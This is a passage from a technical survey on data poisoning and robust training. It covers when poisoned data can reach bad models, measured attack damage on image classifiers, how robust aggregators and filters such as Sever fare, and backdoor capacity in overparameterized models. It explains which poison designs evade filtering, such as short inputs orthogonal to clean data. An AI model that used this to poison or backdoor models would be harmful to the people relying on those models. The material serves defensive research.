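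When the poison is in a shared dataset, momentum has another weakness besides the persistent differences between examples. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a worker's history helps only if the same workers are corrupt in every round. If the corrupt set can change, their lower bound applies to every algorithm. Shuffled data come close to this case because the poisoned examples land with different workers each time. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each batch has 100, about 63% of the batches contain at least one, so there is no clean majority of workers. A filter that inspects individual examples avoids this problem, but it has to handle noise of scale B instead of B/b.

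### Does ordinary training reach stationary points?

The comparison so far assumes that the clean gradient becomes small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption without any corruption in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10 every 30 passes. In each 30-pass period the training loss levelled off, but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same and the noise increased.

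When training continued to 300 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell substantially but the gradient norm did not. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradient norms. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. The exception was a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which fitted its training data and whose gradient norm went to zero.

Their data also allow a rough comparison with Δ. At a training loss of about 2.4, the ImageNet gradient norm was 2.68 when estimated from a few hundred images and 0.70 when estimated from more than 100,000. This difference implies a noise scale of roughly 4,000 to 9,000, within the range that McCandlish and colleagues found. With p = 0.1 and 1% corruption, Δ would then be two to three times the clean gradient. Zhang and colleagues also report a noise level of about 9. If that figure described single images, the noise scale would be only 165 and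 Δ would be 0.4 times the clean gradient. But a noise scale of 165 is too small to explain the fall from 2.68 to 0.70, so the figure probably describes small batches.

The gradient does not vanish because the steps are too large for the curvature. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose gradient changes by at most 100 per unit of distance. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent quickly reaches a stationary point. With 0.04, it overshoots and ends up jumping between a few points forever. The loss averaged over time settles, but the gradient is never zero. In neural networks, lowering the step size does not reliably fix this, because the curvature and the noise tend to rise in response.

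Some networks may have no useful stationary points at all. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) considers networks trained with weight decay in which rescaling some of the weights leaves the rest of the loss unchanged, as normalization layers can cause. The gradient of the rest of the loss then has no component along those weights, so it cannot cancel the weight decay gradient, and the total gradient cannot be zero unless those weights are zero. The weight decay gradient is usually small, though. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and a weight norm of 100, its norm is 0.01, far too small to explain a gradient norm of 0.7.

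### What this does to a stationarity guarantee

The standard proof that robust training reaches a clean gradient norm of about Δ requires a step size of at most 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. Ordinary training of large networks often uses larger steps, so the theorem may not apply. If the final gradient norm is 0.7 and Δ is 2, the final model still satisfies the bound, but so do the models from much of the training run. If Δ is 0.1, training may never satisfy the bound, even without an attacker. In both cases, the bound does not distinguish a well-trained network from a badly trained one.

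The model can also drift while its gradient stays large. For example, with the loss 50x² + f(y) and a step size of 0.02, every step turns x into −x. If x starts at 0.007, the gradient in that direction alternates between 0.7 and −0.7. If an attacker pushes y with Δ = 0.1, y moves wherever the slope of f is below 0.1, even though the clean gradient norm is always at least seven times Δ. The oscillating part of the gradient cancels from one step to the next and does not counteract the push. For training that oscillates, Δ should therefore be compared with the norm of the average clean gradient over many steps, which can be much smaller than the norm at any single step. This average cannot be worked out from the published norms.

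The clean gradient does approach zero in networks that fit all their training data, like the CIFAR-10 model, so a stationarity guarantee describes them accurately. But the gradient spread can also vanish at zero training loss, and Δ then shrinks too, even if the noise scale is large.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing convergence to a point with convergence of the distribution of weights over time. They prove that the average change in the training loss per step goes to zero, without assuming a bound on the curvature, but their result does not determine the value of the loss. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) takes a similar statistical view and studies test performance directly. It also notes that training from different starting points does not generally lead to the same long-run averages of the weights. Early interference could therefore matter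 even if the weights never converge.

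## Which bad models can poisoned data reach, and how much damage has it done to neural networks?

Poisoned data can affect a model only through the gradients of the poisoned examples. This limits which models an attacker can produce, but the limit is weakest for bad models with a small gradient on the clean training loss.

### When the gradients cancel

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a target model poisoning reachable if some set of poisoned examples makes the gradient over all the training data, clean and poisoned, equal to zero at that model. Let F be the clean empirical loss, ρ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and q(w) the average gradient of the poisoned examples. If the corruption fraction is ε, then ρ = ε/(1 − ε), which is almost the same number when ε is small. Under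 plain averaging, w is reachable if

∇F(w) + ρq(w) = 0.

The two terms must have equal length and opposite directions, so

‖∇F(w)‖ = ρ‖q(w)‖.

With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, a target with a clean gradient norm of 0.3 needs poisoned examples whose average gradient has norm 10, while a target with a norm of 0.001 needs only about 0.03. If the clean gradient is zero, no real poison is necessary. Lu and colleagues note that copies of the clean data satisfy the condition, as does any example that the target already fits with zero gradient. Bad models with tiny clean gradients are therefore the easiest targets to reach, and a stationarity guarantee does not exclude them.

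A robust estimator makes the other targets harder to reach. Poisoned examples with an average gradient of length ‖q‖ add roughly ρ‖q‖² to the variance of the gradients, which equals ‖∇F(w)‖²/ρ by the formula above. If a filter tolerates an extra variance of about σ², only targets with a clean gradient of at most about σ√ρ remain reachable. This bound is the gradient error Δ.

### A threshold for classifiers

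For logistic regression, the attacker also needs a minimum amount of poison, however extreme the poisoned examples are. Take two classes with labels 1 and −1, and let x be an input multiplied by its label. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w·x)). The inner product of w with the gradient of this loss gives the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion:

−t/(1 + e^t), where t = w·x.

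An attacker can make this number as large as they like by using an example that the target gets badly wrong. But the number never falls below about −0.28, because the gradient on an example that the target gets right shrinks as the target becomes more confident.

Now let s = w·∇F(w) be the same quantity for the clean loss. If s is positive, the poison has to contribute −s in total, and each poisoned example can contribute at most 0.28 in that direction. The target is therefore out of reach unless

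ρ ≥ s/0.28 ≈ 3.6 w·∇F(w).

The attacker needs 3.6% as many poisoned examples as clean ones if s is 0.01, and 1.8 times as many if s is 0.5. Lu and colleagues prove that this amount is also sufficient when the inputs can be arbitrarily large. On a toy dataset of 200 points, their attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% if and only if the amount of poison reached the threshold.

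When s is negative, any positive amount of poison is enough to reach the model. This is the case for every linear classifier that gets all the clean training examples right, since t is then positive for each example. Such a classifier can still do badly on fresh data, as the linear one that fitted CIFAR-10 did, so the threshold does not protect against bad models that fit the clean data.

The threshold also depends on the target's confidence. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction the same, but for one MNIST target it reduced the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, the attack then lowered test accuracy by 44 points instead of 23.

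For least squares, an attacker can reach any target model with any amount of poisoned data. The gradient of (w·x − y)²/2 is (w·x − y)x, which the attacker can make equal to any vector by choosing the input x and label y. A single poisoned example can therefore cancel the clean gradient at any target. In a small regression experiment, Lu and colleagues reached their target at every poisoning ratio they tried, with poisoned points that lay further from the clean data as the ratio fell. If the magnitude of the data is limited or the gradients are filtered, the attacker can no longer always do this.

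For neural networks, the formula can show that a target is unreachable, but not that it is reachable, because it considers only the last layer and the poison must also cancel the gradients of all the other layers. The formula is also looser with more than two classes. The provable threshold for ten classes is about a quarter of the two-class threshold, although Lu and colleagues found that the two-class threshold predicted their results better.

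### Reachable models are not always reached

A target model is reachable if it is a stationary point of the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. If the loss is convex, the target is then a global minimum, so training should find it or an equally good fit. For a neural network, the target could be a saddle point, or a minimum whose basin is so small that training from random weights almost never enters it. For example, a network that fits every clean example but fails on the test set is reachable with essentially no poison, yet ordinary training rarely finds one. Lu and colleagues say that the definition could also require conditions on curvature or stability, but their theorems do not include such conditions.

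Poisoned data below the threshold for one target model can still do damage, because training can settle at a different bad model. In one experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the target was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean network, and reaching it would take at least 1.29 times as much poisoned data as clean data. But 3% poison lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

### Damage from poison fixed in advance

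In the usual threat model, the attacker prepares the poisoned examples before training and cannot change them afterwards, like someone who plants images or text for others to collect. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) gave the attacker the training data, the network's architecture and the training procedure, but not the test data. They added 3% poison and retrained the network from scratch. A year later, they tried an attack that aims for a chosen bad model by making the gradients nearly cancel at that model. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off test accuracy at 3% poison.

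| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Loss from the 2022 attack | Loss from the 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 |

Crude poison barely reduced accuracy. Changing labels by a fixed rule, with 3% poison, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.01 points and ResNet-18's by 0.16. Even with as many mislabelled images as clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points. With a stronger attack, it seems to matter little whether the attacker adds examples or replaces clean ones. Replacing 3% of the MNIST images reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.62 points, compared with 9.55 when the poison was added.

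The attack behind the 2023 figures did not have to produce valid images, which is an important weakness. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy for the convolutional MNIST network shrank from 9.55 points to 5.87. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the 2023 attack on CIFAR-10 and required the poisoned images to have valid pixel values. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

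Their own attack did much more damage under the same limits. It calculates how each poisoned pixel affects the final model's loss through the whole training run, then adjusts the pixels to increase that loss. Changing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. They evaluated the poison on new networks with different random weights and data order, so the damage did not depend on a particular initialization or shuffle.

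Engstrom and colleagues had modified the training procedure to make these calculations possible, which a real attacker could not do. When they used the same poisoned data with a standard procedure, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack was weaker in this setting, but the 10.2-point drop was still about four times the percentage of images that were poisoned.

A more recent experiment on MNIST provides similar evidence. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that adding 200 crafted examples can lower a network's accuracy by 10 percentage points after five passes through the data, even though the learner shuffles the examples. Five passes may be too few to tell whether the damage lasts or learning is only delayed.

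None of these experiments reports the clean gradient of the damaged network. Lu and colleagues tracked only the gradient on the mixture, and only at their chosen target. But networks of this size usually fit all their training data, including the poison. If the damaged ResNet-18 did so, the gradients on its poisoned examples were close to zero at the end of training, and by the cancellation formula its clean gradient was too. The network would then be a real case of a small clean gradient with a test error about 14 points higher than it should be. Recording the clean gradient at the end of such a run would confirm or refute this inference.

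### Damage from attackers who watch training

An attacker who can see the model during training and choose new data at each step has a great advantage, because the poison doesn't have to work at every point along a training path the attacker can't predict exactly. When the model starts to fit the poison, the attacker can replace it. Such an attacker can push the model almost as freely as the drift argument assumes. This access is plausible in federated learning, where participants receive the current model, but not for someone who plants images on a website.

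*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested such an attacker on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the current weights and the update rule and had separate data from the same distribution, but did not see the clean batch. At every step, the attacker added new images with valid pixel values, whose gradients imitated those of attackers who can send any vector as a gradient.

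With plain SGD and averaging, 1% poison reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters to chance. Three of the four runs with 1% poison diverged. Bouaziz and colleagues report only accuracy, not gradient size, and a run that diverges may not end at a stationary point.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the network was trained. Under Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, the attack never reduced the network to chance accuracy. With 10% poison, the network's best validation accuracy was 65.7%, against 67.1% without an attack, but reaching it took 10 passes through the data instead of 4. Vision transformers, which people usually train with methods like Adam, were also vulnerable, but the attack succeeded far less often and needed more poison. The attack was weaker, too, when poisoned images had to stay closer to real ones.

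Imitating a gradient attack with poisoned data is hard because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, too few to produce every possible gradient of a network with 1.6 million parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned data did less damage overall than the gradients they were imitating, though the worst cases were equally bad.

Changing labels can be enough for an attacker of this kind. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who sees the model and its gradients in each round and chooses which labels to change, but leaves the images unchanged. They report lower accuracy or unstable training with only 5% of the labels changed. Most of their experiments used logistic regression, and the rest used a two-layer network. Changing the same number of labels at random did less harm. For a fixed number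 of changes, the attack worked better when the attacker could choose from a larger set of examples. These label changes did harm, unlike those of 2022, because the attacker chose them carefully and adapted to the model. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

### What robust estimators prevented

Bouaziz and colleagues repeated their attack against MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several gradients instead of picking one. They set it to tolerate 10% corruption, but with only 5% poison, the strongest attack still drastically reduced accuracy, and MultiKrum let through about 91% of the poisoned examples. It filtered out nearly all the poison from two simpler attacks. Overall, MultiKrum made training more robust but slightly reduced accuracy.

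El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their label attack for plain averaging, but it also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging. With a two-layer network, the attack did nearly as much damage as sending shifted gradients directly. The altered examples are real images with possible labels, so their gradients can stay close to the honest ones.

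These three rules are weaker than the spectral filters that achieve an error of σ√ε. The closest test of such a filter used poison fixed in advance. Lu and colleagues applied Sever's outlier score to their 2023 attack on MNIST and removed as many of the highest-scoring examples as there were poisoned ones. At 3% poison, filtering reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 9.55 points to 5.55, and the fully connected network's from 6.10 to 3.22. Against the weaker 2022 attack, it reduced the convolutional network's drop only from 1.11 points to 0.98.

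Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data made it harder to detect, and Sever then reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss only from 5.87 points to 4.36. The filter helped in every test, but the network still lost more percentage points of accuracy than the percentage of data that was poisoned. The experiment shows that a filter can remove many outliers and still leave a model worse than one trained on clean data. It does not show how much damage is possible when Sever's stationarity theorem holds, because it removed a fixed number of examples instead of running Sever in full.

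### Is the damage small, or are the attacks weak?

These results may mean that neural networks are hard to poison. No attack with fixed poison brought a network down to chance accuracy using a few percent poison, and adding more did surprisingly little extra damage. The 2023 attack did 13.7 points of damage to ResNet-18 with 3% poison, and only 18.3 points with as much poison as clean data. Large datasets may also be harder to poison. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks on small linear classification tasks, always with 3% poison, and both did less damage as the training set grew.

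The attacker also needs to know a lot about the victim model, though one good substitute for it may be enough. Poison made for logistic regression on MNIST raised the test error of the two neural networks by less than 0.3 points each. But poison made for the convolutional network raised the fully connected network's error by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison made for the fully connected network itself.

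Lu and colleagues favour the other reading, that existing attacks are under-optimized. They compared poisoning with an attacker who changes the weights directly. Changing the weights by half their length lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by 20 and 25 points. The 2022 poison moved the weights further, by 55% and 74% of their length, but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. Much worse models were therefore within that distance, but the poison did not lead training to them. This could be a limit of poisoning in general or of this particular attack.

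The 2025 result is strong evidence that earlier losses were small at least partly because the attacks were weak. On the same task, with the same share of poison and the same limits on pixel values, one attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 point and the other by 14. Losses of 1 to 5 points are therefore weak evidence of how much damage a stronger attacker could do, at least on small image datasets.

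The amount of computation these attacks need may protect larger models for a while. The 2022 attack needed 162 hours on eight GPUs to poison ResNet-18, and the 2025 attack trains a new model each time it improves the poison. To poison a large language model this way, an attacker would have to train it many times or hope that poison made for a small model also works on a large one.

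## Does having more parameters than examples close the gap?

Neural networks usually have many more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the poisoned examples and still fit the clean ones. The extra parameters help against some kinds of corruption, mainly label errors. But they weaken the stationarity guarantee, because the clean training gradient can be zero at models that behave very differently from one another on fresh data.

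### Every interpolating model is stationary

An interpolating model fits every training example exactly. With the squared loss, the gradient on one example is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), where f(x) is the model's prediction. This is zero when f(x) = y, so an interpolating model has zero gradient on every clean training example, whatever it predicts on new inputs. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradients only approach zero as the model becomes more confident.

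In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and a standard network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, where guessing gives 10%. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks fitted the correctly labelled examples too, so the gradient of the clean training loss was probably close to zero in all of these runs, although the paper doesn't report it.

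Sever computes its outlier scores only after fitting, so if the model fits the poisoned examples too, every score is zero. The filter removes nothing, and Sever returns the poisoned model.

### One clean example and one poisoned example

A linear model with two weights is enough to show the problem. The true weights are w* = (1, 0), and there is one clean example, with input x = (1, 0) and label y = 1. The clean loss is (w₁ − 1)², so its gradient is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 1. Fresh inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, so the expected squared test error is

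‖w − w*‖² = (w₁ − 1)² + w₂².

Gradient descent from zero on the clean example ends at (1, 0), where the test error is zero. If we then add a poisoned example with input (0, 1) and label 5, its loss is (w₂ − 5)². The gradient of this loss changes only w₂, so further training moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The clean loss and the clean gradient stay zero at every step, but the test error rises from 0 to 25.

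Half of the data are poisoned in this example, but with 99 copies of the clean example, plain gradient descent still ends at (1, 5), only more slowly. The poisoned label can also be small. The input (0, 0.2) with the label 1 leads to the same model, because 0.2 × 5 = 1.

Sever's theorem does not apply to this example. At (1, 5) the clean gradient is zero, but the population gradient is 2(w − w*) = (0, 10). The theorem requires the two to be within σ√ε of each other at every w in the domain. If (1, 5) is in the domain, σ√ε must be at least 10, which makes the bound on the population gradient too weak to exclude this model. The same problem arises whenever a linear model has more weights than clean examples, because some direction is then at right angles to every clean input. This is one reason Diakonikolas and colleagues need more examples than parameters to guarantee the condition.

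### How far one poisoned example can move a linear model

Let ŵ be a linear model that fits all the clean examples. Take a poisoned example with input x_p and label y_p, and let u be the part of x_p that is at right angles to every clean input. If u is not zero, gradient descent from ŵ on all the data ends at

ŵ + (r/‖u‖²) u, where r = y_p − x_p · ŵ.

The final model fits every example, and the shift has length |r|/‖u‖. If x_p is orthogonal to the clean inputs, the clean gradient stays at zero throughout. Otherwise it rises and then returns to zero. With several poisoned examples, the shift is Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹r, where the rows of U are the vectors u for those examples and r is now the vector of their prediction errors.

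With least squares, a single poisoned example can cancel the clean gradient at any target model w′. If w′ also fits the clean data, the formula shows that training actually reaches w′ when the attacker sets x_p = w′ − ŵ and y_p = x_p · w′.

The formula also shows that shorter poisoned inputs do more damage. For the same prediction error, fitting the label of an input with a tenth of the length moves the weights ten times as far.

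Starting from zero does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues point out that each step of SGD on a linear model adds a multiple of some training input, so the weights always remain a combination of the inputs. Only one combination fits all the labels:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the inputs. This is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. But the poisoned inputs are also rows of X, so the attacker helps to determine which solution has the minimum norm.

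Neither flatness nor a small norm identifies the model with lower test error. Zhang and colleagues show that the training loss has the same curvature at all linear models that fit the training data exactly. They also fitted MNIST with a kernel method, which is linear in a large set of features. Preprocessing the images lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

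### Can a robust rule ignore the poison?

The calculation so far uses plain averaging. Suppose we replace it with a robust rule whose error is at most a multiple of the current spread of the clean gradients, and training has reached (1, 0) with 99 copies of the clean example and one poisoned example. All the clean gradients are zero, so their spread is zero. The rule must then return exactly zero, and the poison has no effect.

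*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) argues that in distributed training, as an overparameterized model fits every honest worker's data, the honest gradients become more alike and an attacker's gradient becomes easier to recognise. It proves that the average squared gradient norm goes to zero if the variance of the honest gradients is at most B²‖∇F(w)‖² and B² is below 1/(60cε), where ε is the corrupted fraction and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. For 1% corruption and c = 1, B² must be below about 1.7.

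This theorem still bounds only the gradient. Once the spread is zero, a robust rule would keep the model at whichever interpolating solution training has reached, whether that is (1, 5) or (1, 0). The final model therefore depends on the earlier steps, when the spread is still large.

Early in training, a poisoned example can look exactly like a clean one, because each can be the only evidence about its own direction. Suppose the n clean inputs all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The variance of the clean gradients is then exactly (n − 1)‖∇F(w)‖², so it satisfies the bound B²‖∇F(w)‖² with B² = n − 1. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no algorithm can handle all problems satisfying such a bound when the corrupted share is 1/(2 + B²) or more. Here that threshold is 1/(n + 1), which is the share of a single poisoned example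 among n clean ones.

Spectral rules do better because their error depends on the largest variance in any one direction rather than the total variance. If the model is equally wrong on all n examples, that largest variance equals ‖∇F(w)‖², so at 1% corruption the gradient error is only about a tenth of the clean gradient. But when only k clean examples remain unfitted, the largest variance grows to about n/k times ‖∇F(w)‖². Progress is guaranteed only while k is larger than about εn, because a spectral rule cannot distinguish the last εn clean examples from poisoned ones.

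Suppose we know the length of the clean gradients and ignore any example whose gradient is longer. This idealised rule gives an idea of how much protection is possible. The clean inputs are at right angles, as before, and all have the label 1. Training starts at zero with small steps, and the true weight in the poisoned direction is 0. The table shows the final weight in that direction. For standard Gaussian inputs, the test error is the square of this weight.

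| Length of poisoned input | Poisoned label | Final weight, plain averaging | Final weight, idealised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule ignores the first example from the start, because its gradient is five times as long as a clean example's. The second has a short gradient, but the model learns it 25 times more slowly than the clean examples, and the weight has reached only 0.32 by the time its gradient is the longest. The third always looks like a clean example, so the model fits it completely. Under this rule, one poisoned example cannot move the weight by more than 1, whatever its input length and label.

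The argument for robust rules is partly right, at least in this simple case, because the rule limits the harm from a poisoned example to about that of an ordinary wrong label. But no real rule has access to the lengths of the clean gradients, and real datasets contain unusual clean examples that keep the spread large until late in training. Several poisoned examples whose gradients point the same way would also do more damage, unless the rule detects shared directions.

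Experiments in the bucketing paper show that the spread matters. While a network trained on MNIST, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker's updates, which would have no effect if all honest updates were the same. When the workers held similar data, all the rules reached at least 91% accuracy. When each worker held different digits, Krum reached only 53%, even after random pairs of updates were averaged to reduce the spread, while plain averaging reached 93%.

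*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on B² for linear regression, but only with a great deal of data. It shows that one part of the gradient spread grows with the distance from the optimum. This part shrinks as each client uses more fresh examples per round, so large enough batches make it harmless. The paper assumes inputs with identity covariance and a norm of at most R, which implies that R² is at least d. The required batch size grows like R⁴, so each client needs at least on the order of d² fresh examples in every round, more than the model's d parameters.

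### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

Models that fit their training data exactly can have low test error even when some training labels are wrong, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. Fitting the label noise adds errors to the weights. These errors do little harm if there are many directions in which the inputs vary only slightly, because weight errors in those directions barely change the predictions.

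Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two measures describe how many small directions remain after the first k:

- r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constants, the label noise then adds

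(noise variance) × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected squared error. A separate term covers the error in learning the true weights, and it is small only if r₀ is small compared with n.

For example, suppose that one direction has variance 1, a million others have variance 0.000001 each, and there are 1,000 examples. Then k* = 1, R₁ is a million and r₀ = 2. The noise term is 0.001 + 0.001, so fitting all the noise adds about 0.2% of the noise variance to the test error, up to a constant factor. If all the directions had the same variance, the noise term would still be small, but r₀ would be about a million and the model would learn almost nothing about the true weights.

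The theorem assumes untampered data, with inputs drawn independently from one distribution and random label noise with mean zero. *On the robustness of the minimum $\ell_2$ interpolator* (2020) makes no assumptions about the label errors, so an adversary may choose them, but it still assumes that the inputs are clean draws from a Gaussian distribution.

*On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) proves that some interpolators match the best regularised methods when the label errors are as bad as possible. But interpolation can be much worse when the labels have random Gaussian noise of variance σ². If only s of p weights are nonzero, the best regularised methods have an error of order σ²s log(p/s)/n, while the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights has an error of order σ². With s = 10, p = 10,000 and n = 1,000, this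 is about 0.07σ² against σ², ignoring constant factors.

Benign overfitting also depends on the data distribution. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that it generally does not occur when the true relationship is not linear, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) study linear classification when an adversary can flip a limited share of the labels. They prove that the classifier with the largest margin, which gradient descent approaches, is still nearly optimal if there are enough parameters.

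Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extend this to a neural network with one hidden layer. The inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, one for each class. Gradient descent trains the first layer on the logistic loss, from a very small initialization, until the network fits all n examples, including the mislabelled ones. With high probability, the share of fresh examples whose (possibly noisy) label the network gets wrong is then at most

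η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)),

where η is the share of flipped labels, p is the input dimension and C is a constant. The η term comes from wrong labels in the test data, so the second term bounds the clean test error.

The adversary in this theorem is weaker than a data poisoner. It sets the probability that each possible input gets a wrong label. These probabilities average at most η, and the training examples are independent draws from the resulting distribution. The adversary can't change the inputs or choose labels after seeing the sample.

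The theorem also requires p to be at least C n² log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, which would allow only about 22 training examples with δ = 0.05, even if C were 1. The high dimension makes the inputs nearly perpendicular, so the loss on every example falls at about the same rate and no mislabelled example has too much influence. The proof would no longer apply if an attacker added many copies of the same input.

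### Stopping before the model fits the poison

Another approach is to stop training before the model has fitted the wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that this works for a wide network with one hidden layer when the inputs form tight clusters. All the examples in a cluster have the same true label, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart on a scale from −1 to 1. An adversary may change up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in every cluster, in any way, but can't change the inputs. This allows up to 25% wrong labels for two classes labeled −1 and 1, and 2.8% for ten evenly spaced classes.

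Gradient descent first learns what the examples in a cluster have in common. After a number of steps independent of the dataset's size, the network correctly labels every input close to a cluster centre. To fit a wrong label, it must give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires the weights to move a distance of at least order δ/ε₀ from their initial values, where ε₀ is the radius of a cluster.

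Early stopping shows that a smaller clean gradient can mean a worse model. In a cluster with the true label 1, where 20% of the examples are labelled −1, the network first learns the average label, 0.6, which has the correct sign. The clean examples still pull the prediction towards 1, so the clean gradient is not zero. If training continues until the network fits every label, the clean gradient goes to zero, but the network now gives the wrong answer near the mislabelled examples. A rule that picks the model with the smallest clean gradient would choose this later model.

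Their MNIST experiment showed this pattern. With half of the labels corrupted at random, a network with 4.8 million parameters predicted the true labels of almost all its training images when training was stopped early. With longer training, it fitted the corrupted labels and its test accuracy fell.

Early stopping does not always help. In experiments with the original labels, Zhang and colleagues found that test accuracy on ImageNet without regularization peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%, but early stopping did not help on CIFAR-10. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) addresses the question for kernel methods. Choosing when to stop is also hard without clean data to test on.

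### When the attacker also chooses the inputs

All of these positive theorems assume clean inputs, and the earlier example with a million small directions shows why this matters. A typical clean input has a total length of about 1 across those directions. By the formula for the shift, a label error of 1 on such an input moves the weights by about 1, which adds about 0.000001 to the test error. A thousand such errors add about 0.001, which matches the n/R term in the theorem.

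An attacker who chooses the input can make it a thousand times shorter and keep it out of the one important direction. The same label error then moves the weights by about 1,000 and adds about 1 to the test error. One poisoned example would do a thousand times as much damage as errors in all 1,000 clean labels. Gradient descent would need about a million times as many steps to fit the poisoned example as to fit a clean one, so early stopping would prevent nearly all of this damage.

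Recent work on corrupted inputs mostly concerns random corruption. In 2025, Park and Lee extended the bounds for benign overfitting to inputs with random added noise and missing entries, according to Werner's *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026). Werner also ran simulations that trained linear models on 50 examples with up to 5,000 features, after picking 10% to 50% of the examples at random and adding 100 to either the label or a tenth of the input's entries. With 5,000 independent features centred at zero, the minimum-norm interpolator had a test error similar to the same method trained on clean data, and it did better than several robust alternatives.

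These results are weak evidence about what an attacker could do, because adding the value 100 to hundreds of entries gives an input a much larger norm, and inputs with larger norms move the model less. The comparison with clean data is also weak. With 50 examples and 5,000 independent features, the interpolator learns only about 1% of the true signal, so it does little better than a model that always predicts zero, whether or not the data are corrupted. When Werner used features centred at 5, the test error with corrupted labels stayed high no matter how many features there were.

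Other work studies inputs that an attacker designs, mainly for backdoors. A backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, but leaves its other predictions mostly unchanged. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses regularised linear classifiers as the numbers of examples and features grow together, and tracks clean accuracy and the attack's success separately. With the squared loss, the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean inputs vary least. The attack works best at a moderate trigger strength and weakens beyond it.

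Spare capacity makes backdoor attacks possible. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorization capacity as the number of additional, irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorize on top of a correct classifier. The paper proves that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for the inputs the attacker's triggers can produce, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

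No published theorem appears to guarantee low clean test error for an interpolating model when an attacker chooses some of the inputs. For linear regression with plain averaging, such a theorem is impossible without further limits, because one poisoned example can lead training to any model that fits the clean data. A guarantee would need limits on the poisoned inputs, the length of training, or the influence of each example.

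## Does the implicit bias of gradient descent close the gap?

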